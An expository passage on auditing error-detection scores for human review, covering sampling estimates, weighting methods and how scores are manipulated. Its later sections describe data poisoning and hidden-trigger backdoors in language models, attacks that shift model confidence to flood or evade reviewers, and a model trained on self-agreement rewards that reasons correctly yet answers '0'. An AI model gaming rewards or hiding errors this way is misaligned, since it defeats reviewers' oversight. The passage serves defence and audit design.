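Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three language models decide whether the stated purpose of a grant to a US university was research. Three people also read a sample of 651 purposes and settled their disagreements by discussion. All three models differed from the human answer on 3.8% of the sample, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these cases may be contested, since the three people initially agreed on only 77% of the purposes.

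One repeated mistake can matter a great deal in such data. The purpose "Education" alone appears on 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. Every human and machine reader classified it as not research, but if they had all been wrong, no difficulty score would have flagged it for review.

### Checking a random sample

People can find these errors by checking items that the score did not select. Suppose a team has 10,000 items, reviews the 400 with the highest scores and then draws 100 at random from the other 9,600. If reviewers find 3 errors in the random sample, the estimated number missed is

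$$9{,}600\times\frac{3}{100}=288$$

Three errors are not many to base an estimate on. If the true error rate were 0.62%, a sample of 100 would contain three or more errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were 8.5%, the sample would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These rates give a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 820 missed errors. Larger samples narrow it:

| Errors in the random sample | Estimated errors missed | 95% interval |
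| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 to 350 |
| 3 of 100 | 288 | 60 to 820 |
| 12 of 400 | 288 | 150 to 500 |
| 30 of 1,000 | 288 | 195 to 410 |

The sample also gives recall, which most of the studies of flagged items could not report. If 160 of the 400 flagged items were wrong, recall is 160 out of 448, or about 36%, with a range of 16% to 73%. The lift is about 9, with a range of 4 to 18. Even this small audit is therefore enough to show that the score beats random review, but not whether it finds most of the errors.

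A random sample of 100 will include only about five items from a group that makes up 5% of the data, too few to tell whether the score misses more errors in that group. A team that knows which items belong to the group can sample it separately. Suppose 480 of the 9,600 unflagged items belong to it, and reviewers check 50 of those and 50 of the rest. If they find 10 errors in the group and 1 elsewhere, they can estimate that the score missed 96 errors in the group and about 182 outside it. The group's estimated error rate is 20%, ten times the rate for the other items. The estimated total is less precise than it would be from a simple random sample of 100, because most of it now depends on a single error.

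Comparing groups only on reviewed items can be misleading. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions where the true label is known only for people who were accepted, and discusses the pitfalls of measuring group differences among those people alone. A model can predict the missing labels, but the comparison then depends on the model's errors, which may differ between groups.

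### Sampling by uncertainty without biasing the estimate

Random checks of confident answers find few errors, so a team may want to review mostly uncertain items. It can still estimate the overall error rate if every item has some chance of review and the team records that chance. The team then weights each reviewed item by one divided by its probability of selection, a correction called inverse-probability weighting.

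Suppose reviewers check each of 1,000 uncertain items with a probability of 30% and each of 9,000 confident ones with a probability of 1 in 90, about 400 reviews in all. They find 90 errors among the uncertain items and 2 among the confident ones:

$$\frac{90}{0.30}+\frac{2}{1/90}=300+180=480\text{ errors}$$

The estimated error rate is 4.8%. Without the weights, the reviewers would report 92 errors in 400 checks, or 23%. The method doesn't work for a list of the 400 highest-scoring items, because the other items had no chance of selection, so no weight can represent them.

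Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine these weights with a model's predictions. If $Y_i$ is the true value for item $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the prediction, $\pi(x_i)$ is the chance of review and $\xi_i$ is 1 for a reviewed item and 0 otherwise, their estimate of the average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(x_i)+\big(Y_i-f(x_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(x_i)}\Big)$$

For an audit, $Y_i$ could be 1 if item $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $f(x_i)$ the predicted chance that it is wrong. The estimate starts from the predictions and corrects them using the reviews. It is right on average even if the model is poor, because the weighted corrections cancel the model's bias.

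Zrnic and Candès tested the method on survey, census and protein data. They measured how many labels it saved while keeping confidence intervals the same width:

| Quantity estimated | Saved compared with random sampling and no model | Saved compared with random sampling and the same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
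| Relationship between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20% to 25% |

In the survey and protein tests, most of the saving came from using a model at all, and choosing items by uncertainty added a smaller gain.

Confident errors are a problem for this method too. An item's contribution to the variance of the estimate is proportional to

$$\big(Y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi(x_i)}-1\right)$$

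The second factor is 99 for an item with a 1% chance of review and 9 for an item with a 10% chance. If the model is confidently wrong about a few items that are unlikely to be reviewed, the estimate can vary widely depending on whether reviewers draw them. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uncertainty-based probabilities with equal ones. With a budget of 500 reviews for 10,000 items, an even mix guarantees every item at least a 2.5% chance of review, so no reviewed item counts as more than 40 items.

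The right mix of uncertainty-based and random sampling depends on how good the uncertainty scores are. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, trained a model on a small part of the election survey and found that sampling by its uncertainty was worse than sampling at random. They instead estimate the size of the model's errors and choose the mix that should give the lowest variance. In large samples, this does at least as well as either method alone, if the best mix can be estimated accurately.

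Koomullil's test on the grant data supports keeping a minimum probability of review for every text. When some texts had almost no chance of review, the confidence intervals contained the true total less often than they should have. With 100 checked texts, a method that first learned from some of its own reviews had a typical error 42% smaller than that of sampling in proportion to the money involved. That advantage almost disappeared under the strongest model setting Koomullil tried.

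*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the weighting to statistics computed from pairs of items, such as the Gini index of income inequality. AUROC is also computed from pairs, so a team could in principle use a weighted audit to estimate how well its score ranks errors across the whole dataset.

All these estimates assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60% of errors, the sample of 100 probably contained about 5 errors rather than the 3 they found, and the estimate of missed errors rises from 288 to 480. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers reviewers who accept a wrong AI answer when they make too little effort, and proposes adding items with deliberate errors to their work. The share of these planted errors that reviewers catch shows how much to adjust the count, as long as they are about as hard to spot as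 real ones.

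## Tests of deliberate manipulation

Repeated mistakes and shortcuts distort difficulty scores without anyone intending it. Once money or access depends on a score, some people also gain by changing it on purpose, and their aim determines the direction:

| Who | Aim | Change to the score | Effect on review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data seller paid for influential examples | A higher price | Up | Reviewers waste time |
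| Contributor of bad data | No check | Down | Errors get through |
| Model provider | To look reliable | Down | Wrong answers get through |
| Model provider | To turn away certain users | Up, for those users | Their cases stall |
| Outside attacker | To overload reviewers | Up | Real errors wait |
| Developer who rewards confident or consistent answers | A better model | Down, unintentionally | Wrong answers get through |

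An attacker may also care about who does the review. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) considers altered inputs that send cases to a less accurate expert, or to the attacker's associate, who earns more by handling more cases.

### Raising memorization scores

In an online data market, sellers offer datasets, a platform estimates their value, and buyers use the estimates to decide what to buy. A platform might pay more for examples with high memorization scores, since a model can't learn them from the rest of the data. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) tested whether a seller could exploit this by changing only the images they offer. Their seller works alone, doesn't know exactly how the platform computes the score and has no control over training. The most effective of the four alterations they tried doesn't require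 knowing what the other data look like.

They altered 10, 100 or 1,000 images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of digits) and kept the labels. To limit the computation, they estimated memorization scores from 100 models per run instead of thousands. The table shows the results of the most effective alteration on one type of network:

| Dataset | Average score, unaltered images | Increase with 10 altered | Increase with 100 altered | Increase with 1,000 altered |
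| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The increase shrinks as the number of altered images grows, perhaps because the altered images resemble one another and the model can learn the label of one from the rest. That would limit what a seller gains by selling many of them. A score based on confidence during training takes less compute, but its increase on MNIST, measured on another network, grew from 0.67 with 10 altered images to 0.85 with 100. The alterations did not significantly reduce the models' test accuracy, so a buyer who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice them.

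A person would probably notice the most effective alteration, because it leaves little recognisable content in the image. Do and colleagues argue that manual inspection doesn't scale, and that images which look meaningless to people can still be useful for training. That argument is reasonable when a program sets the price, but in a review queue a person looks at every high-scoring item and could reject these images in seconds. They would mainly waste reviewers' time, since 100 of them would take up a fifth of a budget of 500 reviews. The alteration that stayed closest to the original images changed the scores that take less computation by between −0.03 and 0.01, so there is little evidence here that a seller can raise the scores of normal-looking images.

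The person who computes the scores may be dishonest too. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) studies a valuer who colludes with a seller and changes the model but not the data, so inspecting the data would not reveal the manipulation.

### Accuracy, stability and manipulation

Do and colleagues also argue that an accurate model is open to manipulation unless its training method is stable, meaning that no single example can change the result much. Formally, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes $R$,

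$$\Pr[A(S)\in R]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in R]+\delta$$

This is also the definition of differential privacy, a standard for protecting individual records. It puts a ceiling on every memorization score:

$$\mathrm{mem}\ \le\ 1-(1-\delta)\,e^{-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta$ close to zero, no example can score above about 0.1, whatever a seller does to it. But this limit also applies to mislabelled examples, so all scores fall within a narrow range, where random variation between training runs makes the ranking less reliable. By Feldman's argument, a model that can't memorize singletons also loses accuracy on rare subgroups.

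The formal proof doesn't establish the full argument, because it only constructs one stable algorithm that gives inaccurate answers to certain questions. It doesn't show that every accurate algorithm must memorize something. Feldman's results better support the link between accuracy and memorization, at least for long-tailed data.

### Hiding bad training data

To get bad data past review, a contributor needs examples that either receive low difficulty scores or look right to a reviewer. Most of the evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants training examples to make a model misbehave later.

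*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) planted 100 wrongly labelled examples in a language model's training data. Removing the 6.3% of the data with the highest loss caught half of them, about eight times as many as random removal would catch. The planted examples were easy to catch because their labels were wrong and nobody had designed them to have a low loss. The result also depended on when the loss was measured, because every example had a high loss early in training and the model later memorized the planted ones.

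Planted examples are harder to catch when their labels are plausible. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) shows the 20 planted images with the highest loss from each of its datasets, and none is clearly mislabelled. A reviewer who checked only whether the label fits the image would approve them. Even a perfect ranking would be almost useless for review unless reviewers also looked for signs of tampering.

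Some scores can steer reviewers away from planted data. *SAGE* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five ways to select clean data on CIFAR-10, in which several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. Methods that rely on a small set of trusted examples can also fail if that set is contaminated. A single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made one detector worse than random. A team that calibrates its scores on a small checked set therefore needs to know where that set came from.

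### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

After deployment, an attacker can target the uncertainty score. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made tiny changes to ImageNet photographs that lowered a model's confidence in its right answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing the answers.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by letting the model answer only its most confident cases, then averaging its error rate over every possible cut-off. The manipulation raised this average from 7% to 44% for a network called ResNet-50, without changing any pixel by more than about 1 step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The network was wrong on 24% of the images, so random ordering would give an average of about 24%. The altered ranking was much worse than a random one, and a reviewer who started with the least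 confident answers would mostly see correct ones. With full access to another network, Galil and El-Yaniv made almost all of the most confident 20% of its answers wrong.

The attacker must be able to alter images before the model receives them. They must also know which of the model's answers are wrong, or have another accurate model to estimate this. Someone who only wants a particular kind of loan application approved doesn't need that knowledge, because raising the model's confidence in every approval would be enough.

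Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested attacks that either raise or lower a network's confidence. On CIFAR-100, they lowered average confidence from 92% to 47% while accuracy stayed at 88%. A company that sent every answer below 80% confidence to a person would probably have to review most of these images. For images that started near 90% confidence, lowering it by 10 points took a median of about 6 queries to the network, while raising it by 10 points took 31. An attacker may therefore find it easier to flood reviewers than to hide errors from them.

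Existing detectors were less reliable against these changes than against ordinary attacks, which try to change the answer. On CIFAR-100, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the attack only lowered confidence, and the best of the three fell from nearly 1 to 0.90.

The evidence for language models is less clear. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, reduced models' stated confidence by up to 30% by changing prompts in ways meant to preserve their meaning, but the models often changed their answers too. Most of the defences they tried did not help or made things worse. The models they tested, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) later tested three small models and found that a prompt's tone could raise stated confidence and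 weaken its link with the model's internal probabilities. Telling the models to report those probabilities made no significant difference.

Someone who controls a model's training can change its uncertainty more directly. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) reports that further training on 2,000 multiple-choice questions was enough to change how uncertain four language models were when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. A company that downloads a model from an unknown source should therefore test the model's confidence scores as well as its accuracy.

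### Refusing people under cover of uncertainty

A lender could deliberately make its model uncertain about applicants it wants to turn away, then use the low confidence to justify sending them to manual review. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that this is technically possible by training models to be less confident about a chosen group while still predicting the right answers.

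In one test, the group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. They made up about 2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, and accuracy within the group stayed at about 94%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

An auditor can detect the problem by measuring calibration. The training aimed for about 60% confidence on this group, although the model was right 94% of the time. The group is so small that the average calibration error over all applicants rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%. But the error was 11% among predictions with confidence near the target, so the auditor should check each confidence level separately.

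A lender may not want to show its model to an auditor, so Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about a model without revealing the model itself. The lender proves that the model's calibration error is below a public limit at every level of confidence. It cannot make up the confidence values, because the proof also shows that they came from the model it committed to at the start.

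The time the proof takes depends on the size of the model. For the loan model, it took 0.42 seconds per test case, or about 7 minutes for 1,000 cases. For a larger model that estimates age from photographs, it took 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000.

The proof can reveal manipulation only if the applicants it covers include members of the targeted group, and a random set of 1,000 would include only about 22. The auditor also needs to know the applicants' actual outcomes, which a lender has only for those it accepted. Even then, a high calibration error doesn't prove bad intent, since a model can be poorly calibrated by accident.

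### When people and training adapt to the score

When a score is used to decide whose work gets checked, people have a reason to adapt to it, and the score can lose its value even if no one has bad intent. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a large field experiment in Kenya on decision rules based on people's behavior. Rules that accounted for how hard each behavior was to change did better than standard ones. Annotators could adapt to a score too. If a team rechecks every label that differs from a model's prediction, an annotator who wants to avoid rechecks can copy the prediction, which would reduce the number of disagreements even if the labels got worse.

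Training can have the same effect on a model. Developers without an answer key sometimes reward a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that other developers use confidence or entropy as the reward. Reviewers use these same signals to find doubtful answers.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that such training improved accuracy at first, but later agreement jumped and accuracy on new questions collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions. For one question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning, then gave "0" as the final answer. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward. A reviewer who ranked these answers by disagreement would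 put them at the bottom of the list.

The damage may extend to material the model was not trained on. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a model on its own majority answers to questions about charts. Accuracy fell by 8 to 19 percentage points in all five runs on chart types left out of training, measured on a single version of each chart. Agreement among the model's answers also became a less reliable sign of correctness on the chart types used in training. The experiment used only 250 training questions.

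*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* argues that rewarding agreement can sometimes replace checked answers, even when many of the votes are wrong. Success depends on whether the errors push the model in a shared direction, because scattered errors can largely cancel out over a batch of examples. Researchers still disagree about when this works. A sensible precaution is to keep at least one score out of training, use it only for review, and regularly check against human judgments that it still finds errors.

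### What the defences cost and assume

Reserving part of the budget for random reviews costs some of the score's lift, but nobody can avoid those reviews by changing a score. As well as estimating missed errors, they can deter cheating. Suppose a contributor gains $g$ from a bad submission that passes and pays a penalty $F$ if a reviewer catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught is at least

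$$p\ \ge\ \frac{g}{g+F}$$

If a manipulated example has a 5% chance of being checked, the penalty has to be at least 19 times the gain to deter manipulation. If the only penalty is losing the sale, the team would have to check everything. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, studied people who might lie to get past a scoring threshold. They proved that, apart from obvious lies, the best policy is to give the same chance of an audit to every report whose sender could have gained by lying. If the chances differed, people would choose the lies that auditors check least. The proof assumes that an audit always reveals the truth.

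Checking more items also produces more false accusations. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct items, an honest contributor with 100 checked items will face about two. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show that when audits can accuse honest people, the best amount of auditing is just enough to deter cheating. They also find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer frequent checks with mild penalties. Severe penalties are especially unfair when labels are contested, because a contributor could lose money over a reasonable difference of opinion.

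Even without penalties, random reviews can expose a source that submits many bad examples. If someone plants 100 bad examples and reviewers check a random 5% of all submissions, they have over a 99% chance of seeing at least one. With only 10 bad examples, the chance is 40%. Once reviewers find one, they can check everything else from that source.

Scoring examples with several independently trained models takes more computation and relies on the assumption that a change that fools one model won't fool the others. The evidence only partly supports this assumption. When Obadinma and colleagues designed changes against one type of network and tried them on another, average confidence fell from 92% to between 73% and 78%, a much smaller drop than in the direct attack. When they averaged the two networks, confidence still fell to between 64% and 71%. Galil and El-Yaniv found that a group of five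 networks was more resistant than a single one, but the group's average error rate still rose from 6% to 28% in the test where the attacker used similar networks.

If a team reviews every item that at least one model scores as difficult, someone hiding an error must get a low score from every model, but someone flooding the review queue needs a high score from only one. Requiring a high score from every model makes flooding harder but hiding errors easier. When the items under review are training data, the models should also be trained on data from different sources, because a contributor whose data go into every model can influence all the scores.

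Limiting the number of reviews per source takes little effort and protects against flooding. With a budget of 500 reviews and a limit of 25 per source, a seller who submits 1,000 strange images can waste only 5% of the budget. But a source with many real errors will also reach the limit, so the team should hold back the rest of that source's submissions until reviewers have checked a random sample of them.

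The limit also works only if the team knows which accounts belong to the same person. A seller with 20 accounts could fill the whole queue. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no payment scheme can both follow the Shapley value, a standard rule for fair shares, and fully prevent people from gaining by splitting into several identities. It proposes grouping accounts when there is evidence that they belong together. The grouping is only as reliable as the evidence, and it may wrongly combine honest contributors whose data happen to be similar.

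Grouping near-identical items also helps with copied data. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes sellers who duplicate their data to earn more, and notes that leave-one-out values, which compare results with and without an item, don't reward this. The memorization score makes a similar comparison, so a mislabeled item with several copies can get a low score because the model still learns the wrong label from the other copies when one is left out. If the team removes duplicates before computing the scores, no other copies can lower the score of the one that remains.
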